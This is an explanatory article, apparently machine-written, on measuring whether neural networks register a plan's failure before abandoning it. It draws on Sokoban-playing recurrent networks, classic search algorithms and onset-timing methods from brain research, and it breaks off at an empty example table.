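# Testing whether a neural network detects failure before it retracts a plan

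## What does it mean for a network to detect failure before it drops a plan?

Some neural networks work out a plan internally before they act. Researchers can read such a plan from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it computes, and can follow the plan as it grows. Sometimes the network drops part of a plan and replaces it with something different. It may have detected that the first plan would fail, or it may have changed the plan for another reason. One way to find out is to check whether a sign of failure appears in the activations before the plan changes.

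A maze has a single junction. The left corridor runs three squares and ends at a wall, and a longer corridor on the right leads to the exit. A searcher turns left, walks up to the wall, comes back to the junction and goes right.

Before the searcher reached the wall, the *plan* was to go left and keep going. A network's plan is the sequence of future moves, or the provisional answer, that an observer can read from its activations at a given moment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats plans as sequences of potential future actions. The left corridor is a *dead end*, a state from which the searcher cannot reach the goal without undoing earlier choices. *BODHI* (2026), a study of how language models branch and backtrack, uses a stricter definition for mazes, in which the goal is reachable only by reversing the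 last move. By either definition, the searcher was in a dead end from the first square to the left but discovered this only at the wall. A *failure signal* is network activity that indicates the current plan cannot work, and it corresponds to the searcher's discovery. A *plan retraction* is the removal or sharp weakening of part of a plan that the network had already represented, and it corresponds to the searcher turning round.

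The test goes through the retractions one by one. For each, a researcher finds two onsets, an onset being the first moment at which a signal has begun according to a stated rule, and subtracts:

$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{retraction}} - t_{\text{failure signal}}$$

If the failure signal begins in the fifth round of computation and the leftward plan collapses in the seventh, the lead time is +2. Swapping the two onsets gives −2, which means the network dropped the plan before any failure signal appeared in its activations. A retraction may also have no failure signal, and therefore no lead time. A tally has to report those retractions too, because leaving them out would make detection look more common than it is.

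These tests have become more urgent because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Sokoban and the DRC(3,3) network

Much of the closest evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player moves around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the level is lost, even though the game may continue for many more moves. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playable area. During training, a network gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for each box it takes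 off a target and 0.1 for each move.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) points out that planning matters in Sokoban even though the network observes the entire board at every step. Unlike the searcher in the maze, who learns about the wall by walking up to it, the network has the wall in its input from the start. If the network discovers anything new during planning, it is that its *plan* has run into the wall.

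The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, an architecture Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state and updates it with each new input. A ConvLSTM arranges that state as a grid. In the Sokoban networks, the grid has one cell for each square of the board, with 32 channels (32 numbers) per cell in each layer, and each cell's new value depends on the three-by-three patch around it. DRC(3,3) stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack three times on each observation. Each run is called a *tick*. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so nine layer updates happen in sequence before each move. A small output network then turns the result into up, down, left or right. The internal state carries over to the next move, so a plan can keep developing across moves as well as ticks.

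The network learned only from reward. It was not given a simulator of the game or a search procedure, which is what "model-free" means in this literature.

Two groups have trained networks of this design and studied their internals. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained another for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces that second network's planning to particular channels and weights. A finding about one network may not hold for the other, even though they share an architecture.

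DRC(3,3) is attractive for the timing test because it runs three ticks per step. When Bush and colleagues forced their network to stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the plan they read from it became more accurate over those 15 ticks. Much can therefore happen between two moves, and a researcher who looks only once per move will miss the order in which it happens. The small patches also help because, apart from a pooled summary of the whole board, each layer update carries information only one square further. A sign of failure that starts at the far end of a corridor needs several updates to reach the junction where the plan has to change, which leaves a delay that a researcher can hope to measure.

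### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues ran their network through 3,000 episodes and recorded its activations along with what it later did. They then trained a linear classifier to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. For each possible answer, the classifier multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the products, then picks the answer with the highest total. The same kind of probe did far worse when trained on the raw picture of the board, so the probe on the activations was using something the network had computed. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that the second network's plan can be read without a probe, directly from channels they named path channels. These channels are active on the squares from which a box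 or the agent will move in a particular direction.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it, a limitation that the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also stresses. For example, in the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used one probe to predict the directions in which the agent would walk and another to predict the directions in which boxes would move. The walking probe was fairly accurate, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 72 out of 100. But when they altered the activations so that this probe gave a different answer, the agent's action changed to match in only about 7 percent of cases. For the box probe, which scored 86, the figure was about 49 percent.

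That second measurement is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see what changes downstream. It comes in several forms.

*Steering* pushes the activations in a chosen direction. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. They added the probe's vector for "no box will leave this square" at the squares of the short route, and the vector for the first push of the long route at the box's starting square. Doing this in the last layer made the network solve the level by the long route in about 81 percent of attempts, compared with 4 percent when the vectors came from untrained probes.

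*Ablation* means removing something from a network. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the memory that the path channels carry from one step to the next, the share of levels the network solved fell by about 58 percent. Wiping the remaining channels lowered it by about 10 percent. There are fewer of those channels, but wiping the same number of randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41 percent.

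*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. In the usual version, which *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes for language models, a researcher prepares two inputs that differ in one controlled way, runs the network on the second, and overwrites the activations at one layer with those from the first. If the output reverts to what the first input produced, that layer matters for the difference. To test a suspected failure signal, a researcher could use two mazes that differ only in whether a corridor is blocked, and copy the suspected activity from the blocked maze's run into the open maze's run. If the network then retracts its plan to use the open corridor, the activity has some influence on the plan.

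### Why a plan can change without failing

When a route disappears from a readout, the readout alone is not enough to tell why. In one example from Bush and colleagues, the probe first decodes a short, tempting route for a box and a few steps later a longer one. The short route was infeasible, and they suggest that the network evaluated it and adapted. They may well be right, but the probe decodes only where boxes will go, so the readout would look the same if the short route had faded and the longer one had then replaced it. Taufeeque and colleagues saw a similar revision in their network and found no mechanism that compares the values of different plans.

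Their 2025 analysis of the weights gives good reason for the caution, because plans in the same network also change for reasons other than failure, such as competition between routes. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target. Both were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other through inhibitory connections between channels for different directions. When the researchers cut the relevant connections, both routes stayed. In another level, they started the network with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. Both routes reached the target, but the network kept the longer one, whose activity was stronger on arrival. It pruned the shorter route even though nothing was wrong with it and it was better by the ordinary standards of the game.

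New input also removes parts of plans. After every move, the network receives an updated picture of the board, and the new positions of the agent and the box cancel that part of the plan because the move succeeded.

Plans also drift on boards of 40 by 40 squares, which are far larger than the 10 by 10 training boards. The activity that carries a plan weakens as the plan gets longer, and the plan does not get past 10 to 15 squares. Strengthening the recurrent weights helps up to a point, but in one trial with stronger weights the plan became stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and at random. A probe trained on small boards might well register a burst of retractions in that trial, even though no failure caused them.

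Definitions used outside Sokoban often have the same ambiguity. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a backtrack whenever one answer leads for at least three steps and a different, final answer later does the same. This rule depends only on which answer leads, not on whether the first one had failed. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the written reasoning of language models as a tree of branches, does check the branch that the model leaves. It counts a switch as justified if the branch was dead and as a fault if the branch could still have led to a solution. There is a failure to detect only when the branch was dead.

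### Obstacle, forecast and failure

Finding some activity that precedes the retraction and has to do with trouble is not enough either, because three kinds of activity fit that description. A *static obstacle signal* marks a wall or other fixed barrier whether or not any plan runs into it. A *forecast of failure* predicts a bad outcome before any error or dead end has been reached. A failure signal indicates that the plan now held cannot work, and it is the only one of the three that amounts to detection in the sense of the test. In the maze, with a network doing the planning, they come apart like this:

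| Current plan | Static obstacle signal | Forecast of failure | Failure signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right, away from the wall | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Heads left, not yet into the corridor | Active | Possibly active | Silent |
| Goes left and runs into the wall | Active | Possibly active | Active |

All of this can happen before the agent moves. "Runs into the wall" means the plan already contains the impossible move.

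The obstacle signal is the easiest to mistake for detection. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a path stops growing at walls and targets because the path channels receive negative input there, either directly from the picture of the board or from channels that represent its fixed features. Since the walls are in the picture from the first tick, a signal that merely marks them will precede practically every retraction, and mistaking it for a failure signal would produce a positive lead time nearly every time. Keeping the wall fixed while varying the plan can separate the two, since activity that stays the same when the plan goes elsewhere represents the wall rather than the plan's failure. They may still be hard to separate in practice, because the same researchers argue that negative activity at a wall can also travel back along a path that has run into it and prune that path.

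Forecasts are a problem mostly in language models. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's written solution to a mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.79 from the first reasoning step alone, before any error appeared in the text. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5.) At that point there may be no failed plan to detect, and the model may just be facing a hard question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives this reading some support. It reports that early in the reasoning, hidden states add little to what the difficulty of the question already predicts, although they still help to separate two answers to the same question.

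*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how far a forecast can be from detection. The researchers took written solutions from two reasoning models, stopped each wrong one at many points, and had the model continue several times from each point. A solution was recoverable at a given point if some continuations still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the one from which the success rate stays at or below one in ten for the rest of the solution, which is similar to entering a dead end. Their main probe predicted a wrong final answer reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. They call this "detection", but in the terms of the timing test it is closer to a forecast. No single probe they tested located the failing step more accurately than a rule that uses only the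 solution's length and guesses a late step. In the larger model, the probe's predicted chance of success did dip at the failing step, compared with other steps at a similar depth, but they could not detect such a dip in the smaller one.

Part of the difficulty is the definition, as Subhnil and colleagues acknowledge. Which step counts as the failing one depends on how the rest of the solution turns out, so the activations up to that step may not contain enough information to identify it. Similarly, an observer with a map can see that the searcher has gone wrong at the first square of the left corridor, before the searcher has any way of knowing. The lead time starts when something in the network's own activity first marks the plan as failed, which may be several steps after the failing step.

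## Do search algorithms always find a failure before they change course?

Some search algorithms change course only after a failure, but others, including some very good ones, regularly leave a line of search that had nothing wrong with it. A programmer can follow every operation of a textbook algorithm and see exactly why it changes course, which is rarely possible with a trained network. It therefore helps to work through the timing test on paper with known algorithms first, to see what order of events each would produce.

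### Depth-first search

The searcher in the maze was doing depth-first search with backtracking, which follows one path as far as it goes and then returns to the last point with an untried option. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of the algorithm, which keeps a path, checks whether the next state is valid, and removes the last state from the path when the check fails.

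Suppose the start leads to A and B. A leads to C and D, which are dead ends, and B leads to the goal. The search goes to A (operation 1) and then to C (2). It checks C, finds a dead end (3), and removes C from its path (4). It tries D (5), finds another dead end (6), and removes D (7). It then checks A, finds that it has tried both branches (8), and removes A (9). Finally, it goes to B (10) and reaches the goal (11).

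The plan here is the path, and the search retracts part of it three times, at operations 4, 7 and 9. Each retraction comes one operation after the check that prompted it, so all three lead times are +1. They must be positive because the program removes a state only in response to a failed check.

A was a dead end from operation 1, but the search established this only at operation 8. Timing the failure from a map of the tree would therefore give A a lead time of +8 instead of +1.

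### Conflicts and restarts in SAT solvers

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one condition in each clause must hold. Many solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*. They guess a value for one variable at a time, and each guess opens a new level. After each guess, they work out which other values it forces. If all the conditions in a clause but one are false, the remaining one must be true. The assignment so far is a provisional answer, so it counts as a plan for the timing test.

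Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, work through a formula with these six clauses (with the variables renamed here, ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not"):

$$(c \lor b \lor \lnot p)\quad (c \lor \lnot q)\quad (p \lor q \lor r)\quad (\lnot r \lor \lnot s)\quad (a \lor \lnot r \lor \lnot t)\quad (s \lor t)$$

The solver has guessed that *a* is false at level 2 and that *b* is false at level 3. At level 5 it guesses that *c* is false. Because *c* is false, *q* must be false, and because *b* and *c* are both false, *p* must be false too. Then *r* has to be true to satisfy (p ∨ q ∨ r). A true *r* makes *s* false and, since *a* is false, also makes *t* false. But the last clause requires *s* or *t* to be true, so the solver has reached a *conflict*, a clause whose conditions are all false.

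The solver now traces the conflict back through the steps that produced it and finds that a true *r* together with a false *a* is enough to cause it. It adds a new clause, (a ∨ ¬r), to rule out that combination. Then it *backjumps* to level 2, the lowest level at which the new clause forces a variable's value. Since *a* is still false there, *r* must be false.

As in depth-first search, the failure comes before the retraction, but the retraction is much broader. The backjump discards the guesses at levels 3, 4 and 5, even though the guess at level 4 had no part in the conflict. GRASP, an earlier solver, would have stayed at level 5 after the same conflict and gone further back only if another conflict followed. So even when a failure always comes first, a solver may discard parts of a plan that had no part in the failure.

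The same solvers also *restart*: they cancel all their guesses and begin again, keeping the learnt clauses. In the source code of MiniSat, a small solver that Eén and Sörensson describe in *An Extensible SAT-solver*, the restart is in the branch of the main loop that runs only when the solver has found no conflict (Debian's *Solver.C*). MiniSat restarts when its count of conflicts reaches a limit, which starts at 100 and grows by half each time.

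Marques-Silva and colleagues give two reasons for restarting. First, the solver has a real chance of meeting a problem that takes exponentially longer than any before it, and a randomised restart will very probably explore a different part of the tree. Second, the solver keeps revising its ranking of which variable to guess next, but it can't apply the new ranking to guesses it has already made. Neither reason requires anything to be wrong with the current assignment, which might well have led to a solution.

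The solver restarts after a scheduled number of conflicts, so a restart could easily produce a false positive in a timing test. The solver has already analysed each of those conflicts and changed the assignment that caused it. A researcher who paired every retraction with the most recent conflict would still record a positive lead time for the restart. The test must pair each retraction with a failure of the plan that the solver holds at that moment.

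### Best-first search and A*

Best-first search keeps a list of all the partial routes it has found, scores each one, and always extends the route with the best score. A* (pronounced "A star") is a version that scores a route ending at point *n* by

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g* is the distance covered so far and *h* an estimate of the distance still to go. Lower is better. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true distance, A* finds the shortest route.

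A standard textbook example looks for the shortest road from Arad to Bucharest in Romania, with straight-line distance as the estimate. A* goes first to Sibiu, and then the scores, in kilometres, develop like this:

| City just examined | Best score on from there | Best score elsewhere | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibiu | Rimnicu Vilcea, 220 + 193 = 413 | Timisoara, 447 | Continue |
| Rimnicu Vilcea | Pitesti, 317 + 100 = 417 | Fagaras, 239 + 176 = 415 | Switch to Fagaras |
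| Fagaras | Bucharest, 450 + 0 = 450 | Pitesti, 417 | Switch to Pitesti |
| Pitesti | Bucharest, 418 + 0 = 418 | Timisoara, 447 | Finish |

A* leaves the road through Rimnicu Vilcea because the estimated total distance through Fagaras is 415, compared with 417 for continuing. The road it leaves turns out to be the shortest, and A* returns to it a step later. The switch away from Fagaras is even stranger for the timing test, because A* has just reached Bucharest by that route and sets aside a complete, working plan because another might be shorter.

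Whether these switches are retractions depends on what one calls the plan. A* keeps both routes on its list. But someone who could read only the leading route would see one plan replace another twice, without any failure signal.

A* switches routes when another route scores better, though the worsening score on its current route could be considered a kind of failure signal. The best score on the Rimnicu Vilcea branch rose from 413 to 417 just before the switch. If Fagaras had scored 430, the Rimnicu Vilcea score would still have risen to 417, but A* would have continued to Pitesti. Yang and colleagues describe A* as using such estimates to backtrack early, while simpler algorithms wait for a terminal state. The switch depends on a comparison with another route, as it does when a stronger route suppresses a weaker one in the Sokoban network, whereas a real failure would not depend on the alternatives.

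A* can also encounter real failures. If every road out of Rimnicu Vilcea had been closed, A* would have switched branches after reaching a dead end. It can also switch before it finds a failure, by leaving a branch for one with a better score and finding only on a later visit that the first branch was blocked.

### Dead-end filling

Some algorithms look for dead ends without ever trying a route. *Dead-end filling* needs a view of the whole maze. It finds every open square, other than the start and the exit, that has only one open neighbour, and fills it in as if it were a wall. Filling a square can turn the next one into a dead end, so the algorithm repeats this until no dead ends are left. In the maze with the three-square corridor on the left, it fills the square by the wall, then the middle square, then the square beside the junction. If the maze has no loops, only the route from the start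 to the exit remains.

The algorithm marks the dead end at once and never has a plan to go left, so it has nothing to retract.

At least one kind of trained network may work this way. In February 2023, Adrià Garriga-Alonso trained a recurrent network on 9×9 mazes and then ran it on a 33×33 one. He did this at the research organisation FAR AI, and the work led to the study of Sokoban networks. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) introduced the network's design. The network takes a picture of a maze and produces one with the route in white and everything else in black. During training it is scored after a random number of iterations, which pushes it towards having a usable answer at any stage.

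Garriga-Alonso plotted the output over 40 iterations and inferred a procedure from the plots. Obvious dead ends turn negative, meaning "not on the route", while the start and the goal turn positive. Both values spread along the corridors, but they stop at a junction until all but one of its paths have filled. The junction then turns positive if any of the filled paths is positive, and negative otherwise. Garriga-Alonso later recognised this as dead-end filling. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* similarly describes a recurrent maze network as discarding squares with only one remaining neighbour at each step.

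Garriga-Alonso's evidence is a visual reading of one unrolled maze, and no intervention checked it. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They took a network that Bansal and colleagues had trained and compared its outputs with those of dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes. The outputs matched in 98.8 percent of the mazes. Many of the mazes had loops, which dead-end filling cannot remove because every square on a loop keeps two open neighbours. The network also left the loops in its answers. This is evidence against the network using depth-first search, which would have returned a single path.

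The network does not match dead-end filling on some mazes that differ from its training mazes. In training, the start square always had exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more than one, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent, although dead-end filling would have solved those mazes. They conclude that the network has learned the algorithm only approximately.

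Knutson and colleagues compared the finished outputs, which doesn't establish the order of the steps, because a network could sketch a wrong route and erase it on the way to the same picture. They cite some evidence from earlier work by Schwarzschild and colleagues that the intermediate stages match too. They also found that the network's internal state usually never settles. After 3,000 iterations it was still alternating between two states in most mazes, even though the answers were correct, so a change in activations is not enough to establish that a plan has changed.

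Dead-end filling could also pass a careless version of the timing test. Before the filling starts, every open square is still a candidate for the route. If a probe treated those candidates as a plan, filling the left corridor would look like retracting a plan to go left. The mark by the wall appears in the first round and the square beside the junction fills in the third, which would give a spurious lead time of +2. A longer corridor would increase this spurious lead time.

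### The order each algorithm predicts

| Algorithm | Is there a failure signal? | Is a plan retracted? | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search with backtracking | Yes, when no untried option remains | Yes, one state at a time | Failure signal |
| Clause learning: conflict and backjump | Yes, a clause whose conditions are all false | Yes, often several levels at once | Failure signal |
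| Clause learning: restart | Not for the current assignment | Yes, every guess | No failure signal to time |
| Best-first search and A* | Only at a real dead end | Yes, if the plan is the leading route | Often no failure signal to time |
| Dead-end filling | No, it marks dead ends whether or not a plan uses them | No | Dead-end marks come early, but no retraction follows |

A network that had learned something like A* could find the shortest route on every board and still fail the ordering test, because many of its retractions would have no failure signal before them. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that a network searches badly or doesn't search.

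Early dead-end marks are weak evidence of backtracking. The Sokoban networks receive the whole board as input, as dead-end filling requires, so they could mark a blocked corridor before any plan goes near it. To show backtracking, a researcher needs to show that the plan enters the corridor first, the failure signal follows, and only then does the plan withdraw. These events were operations 2, 3 and 4 for C in the depth-first example, and dead-end filling has no equivalent of operation 2.

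## How is it measured which signal came first?

The hard part of calculating a lead time is determining when each signal began to change. A change is detectable sooner in a strong, clean readout than in a weak, noisy one. If the failure signal has the cleaner readout, it can therefore appear to come first even when both signals began to change at the same moment.

### From a recorded run to a lead time

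The researcher first needs to establish when the plan failed, which in Sokoban can be determined from the rules of the game. At every tick, the researcher reads the network's plan and runs it in a small program. The plan fails at the first tick when it contains a push into a wall or a push that a solver finds leaves the level unsolvable. Activity that rises before that tick is at most an obstacle signal or a forecast.

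Retractions are measured from the plan readout. In one workable definition, a square joins the plan once its readout has been active for two ticks in a row, and the network has retracted it once the readout has then been inactive for two in a row. A square that a box has just left doesn't count as retracted, because the plan succeeded there.

The researcher then looks for the onset of the failure signal both before and after the retraction, because a rule that covers only earlier ticks can't return a negative lead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use such a rule to date a model's commitment to an answer. They had a small language model answer simple arithmetic questions in a fixed format that put the verdict last. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), they computed how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other. They dated commitment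 from the first token before the verdict at which this preference matched the final answer by a set margin and did not flip again. The average lead was between 17 and 31 tokens in the main conditions. The size of that lead is informative, as is the model's early commitment in nearly every run, but the lead's positive sign is not, because the rule can't produce a negative one. In a test of failure detection, the same rule would miss every case in which the retraction came first.

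The tally also needs an entry for ties, alongside the one for retractions without a failure signal.

### Onset rules

Researchers need to date the failure signal and the retraction by the same rule. Suppose a failure readout takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 over seven ticks. It first passes 0.5 at tick 3, where it also makes its largest jump, but it drops back at tick 4 and passes 0.5 for good only at tick 5. If the plan readout changed in exactly the same way, a researcher who dated the failure signal by its first crossing and the retraction by its last would find that the failure signal came two ticks earlier.

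The simplest rule is to date each signal from its first *threshold crossing*. Noise can cause a brief crossing, so researchers often require the signal to stay above the threshold for a minimum time. *Beyond core object recognition*, a study of how people recognise partly hidden objects, dates a signal in brain recordings from the first moment at which decoding is better than chance for at least ten milliseconds in a row. *Comparing effect latencies in the visual world paradigm*, which tests such rules on simulated eye-tracking data, includes one that also requires a minimum effect size, to guard against changes that are statistically significant but too small to matter.

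*Change-point fitting* divides a series into stretches with different averages, and sometimes different amounts of variation, and takes the best-fitting boundary as the onset. A simpler related method uses the largest single jump. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three language models' written reasoning after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. On mathematics problems, one model's largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times its second largest. Most reasonable rules would agree on the onset of a jump that abrupt, but they would disagree more about a signal that builds up slowly.

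Some change-point methods always return a boundary, even when the signal did not change. This is a serious problem here because some retractions have no failure signal. The researcher therefore needs to show that a change occurred before estimating when it happened.

The third rule uses the *last change of the readout*, after which the decoded answer stays the same. It can give a much later date than the first correct answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed to the right answer only if it never gives a wrong one when the researchers interrupt it later. Halfway through the written reasoning, at most 18.8 percent of runs met this standard in any combination of models tested, even though the models could sometimes produce the correct answer from the question alone. The last change is a natural date for a lasting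 retraction, but it suits a failure signal less well because the signal may fade after having its effect.

### Ticks, layers and tokens

Ticks show the order of events most clearly, since everything in tick 4 finishes before tick 5 begins. The usual problem is that activations are saved too rarely. In the Sokoban network, for example, ticks 4, 5 and 6 make up the second step. If the failure signal begins at tick 4 and the plan collapses at tick 6, but the researcher saved activations only at the end of each step, both changes first appear at the end of the second step. The record would look the same if the plan had collapsed at tick 4 and the failure signal had begun at tick 6.

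A recorded lead of zero steps can therefore mean a true lead of anywhere from −2 to +2 ticks, and a recorded lead of one step can mean anywhere from +1 to +5. No statistical method can recover which signal came first within a step, so the researcher can only record more often or report a tie.

Other networks do even more computation in each step. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) studied two small networks, HRM and TRM, that solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles with a high-level state and a low-level state. In one reasoning step on a maze, TRM goes through three high-level phases with four low-level calls in each. The answer the researchers decoded after the first step already contained much of the final solution. If either network drops a wrong route on the way, much of that process may be over before a once-per-step recording begins.

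Layers give a finer order within a tick, since they run one after another. However, a signal that appears in the first layer of the Sokoban network may not have caused a change in the third, because *skip connections* carry information past the layers in between. Every layer of that network receives the encoded picture of the board directly, so the third can respond to a wall independently of the first. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have skip connections throughout. Each layer adds its output to a running total that every later layer reads. If a probe first finds a failure signal in layer 20 and a plan change in layer 24, both may come from something layer 5 added to the total.

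A language model processes tokens in order and passes each one through all its layers. Inside the model, information can move to later tokens and to higher layers, but never to a lower layer. Suppose a failure signal appears in layer 30 at token 100 and the plan changes in layer 12 at token 101. The failure signal comes one token earlier, but it can reach layer 12 only through the word the model wrote in between, which becomes the next input. If that word has nothing to do with the failure, the signal probably had no part in the change. By contrast, a signal in layer 12 at token 100 could easily have affected layer 30 at the same token, even though the two have the same token number. Each onset therefore needs two coordinates, a token and a layer.

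### Why the more sensitive readout seems to come first

Suppose the failure signal and the plan both start to change just after tick 5. The researcher measures each readout in standard deviations of its own ordinary noise. The failure readout rises by 1.0 per tick and the plan readout moves by 0.4. With a threshold of 2, the failure readout crosses at tick 7 and the plan readout at tick 10. The calculated lead is 3 ticks, but the true lead is zero because both changes started at the same time.

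For a threshold θ and slopes *s*, the size of the error is

$$\text{false lead} = \theta\left(\frac{1}{s_{\text{plan}}} - \frac{1}{s_{\text{failure}}}\right) = 2\,(2.5 - 1) = 3$$

The bias can also hide a real lead. If the two slopes were swapped, so that the plan readout was the steeper one, a lead of 3 ticks would disappear.

Researchers who record brain activity have long worked on this problem. In 2019, Sassenhagen and Draschkow warned against estimating start times with the most popular test for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. The test groups neighbouring time points into clusters and tests each cluster as a whole, so it does not control the error in the cluster's start time. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, compared that method with five others on simulated recordings in which the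 true onset was 160 milliseconds.

All six methods typically estimated the onset too late, by between 22 and 44 milliseconds. The cluster method was late by 34 milliseconds and a simple change-point method by 24. The method with the smallest typical error also had the most variable estimates, and put the onset too early in almost a third of the simulations.

The cluster method's delay fell from 34 to 18 milliseconds when the number of trials per condition rose from 50 to 150. Two signals with the same true onset would therefore typically appear 16 milliseconds apart if one were measured over 50 trials and the other over 150.

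Averaging over more cases did not remove the bias. When Rousselet combined 20 simulated participants, the variance of the change-point estimates fell from 263 to 16, but the estimates were still 24 milliseconds late. Pooling thousands of retractions may likewise produce a very precise estimate of a lead that is entirely due to bias.

The cheapest check is to repeat the calculation with several thresholds. For the two signals in the example, following the lines between ticks gives:

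| Threshold | Failure readout crosses | Plan readout crosses | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

The apparent lead is proportional to the threshold, so extrapolating to a threshold of zero gives the true lead of zero. Real signals seldom rise in straight lines, and noise rules out the lowest thresholds, so this extrapolation is more useful as a warning than as a correction. Zhang and colleagues also tried higher thresholds and report that commitment came later but still before the verdict.

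Another remedy is to match the sensitivity of the two readouts. Rousselet points out that a bias cancels in a comparison if it affects both signals equally, which may not hold when they differ in shape or signal-to-noise ratio. A researcher can bring the readouts closer in sensitivity by adding noise to the stronger one until both detect a change of known size equally fast.

Scaling each signal to its own peak is a variant of this. *Humans can efficiently look for but not select multiple visual objects*, a study of visual search, uses the first point at which decoding exceeds half its peak. In the example, if both signals rise for five ticks and stop, the peaks are 5 and 2, and both readouts reach half their peak midway between ticks 7 and 8, which removes the false lead. But if both keep rising until they reach 4, they pass half their peak at ticks 7 and 10, and the false lead returns. The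 rule works only when the two signals take equally long to develop.

The most direct remedy is simulation. The researcher takes stretches of real recording in which nothing happens, adds an artificial change at a known tick, with the size and slope each readout usually shows, and runs the whole analysis. In the example, this would give a delay of 2 ticks for the failure readout and 5 for the plan readout, so the researcher would subtract 3 ticks from the measured gap between them. Simulation also reveals errors introduced by data cleaning. If each tick is smoothed with its neighbours, a change at tick 6 affects the value at tick 5, and if only one readout is smoothed, that readout appears to change one tick too early.

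### What the probes learned, and when

A probe trained at one tick may fail at another even when the information is present. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the last of the three ticks in each step, then applied them at all 15 ticks of extra thinking time. The decoded plans improved steadily, so the probes transfer to some degree. But if the network stores a plan slightly differently in the first tick of a step, the probe will detect it late, and a failure probe may have a different delay.

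Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when the wording of a question changed. Probes tracked the model's preference closely when trained and tested on the same wording, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, but did worse on wordings they had not been trained on. A single probe trained on several wordings together also did well. The activations contained the information for every wording, but its direction shifted from one wording to another.

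A probe may detect a signal late only because the activations did not resemble its training data until then. Brain researchers check for this by training a classifier at each moment and testing it at every other moment. In *Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism*, an EEG study of how people respond to rare stimuli, classifiers trained on the first 150 milliseconds transferred poorly to other times, while those trained on about 350 to 700 milliseconds transferred more widely. Training a probe at each tick of a network and testing it at every other tick would show whether a late onset is real.

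Labels can also shift the measured times. Bush and colleagues label each square by what the agent does later, so when the network will soon drop a plan, the label already describes the replacement. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would never show the dropped plan. In practice the probe does show some dropped plans, presumably because most plans survive and it mainly learns what a current plan looks like. Still, any skill at predicting the eventual route would make retractions look earlier than they are, which would shorten the measured lead of failure detection over retraction.

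The opposite error is easier to make with a failure probe. If the researcher labels failures using the network's own retractions, the probe learns whatever precedes a retraction, including signs of competition from a better route. The failure signal will then almost certainly appear to come before the retraction. The labels should instead be based on whether the plan fails in the game, and they should cover failed plans that the network kept and sound plans that it dropped.

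Even a well-trained probe may be imprecise about timing. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise from the activations when a model had settled on its final answer, then compared when the probes fired with the sentence where confidence jumped most. On the kind of mathematics problem used in training, the probes fired at exactly that sentence in 27, 15 and 4 percent of cases for the three models, and too early in 6, 16 and 2 percent. This is precise enough for their purpose, which was to stop a model that has finished thinking, but it would be poor evidence that one signal came a single sentence before another.

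### Averages can reverse the order

Five runs are enough to show how an average can mislead:

| Run | Failure signal | Retraction | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
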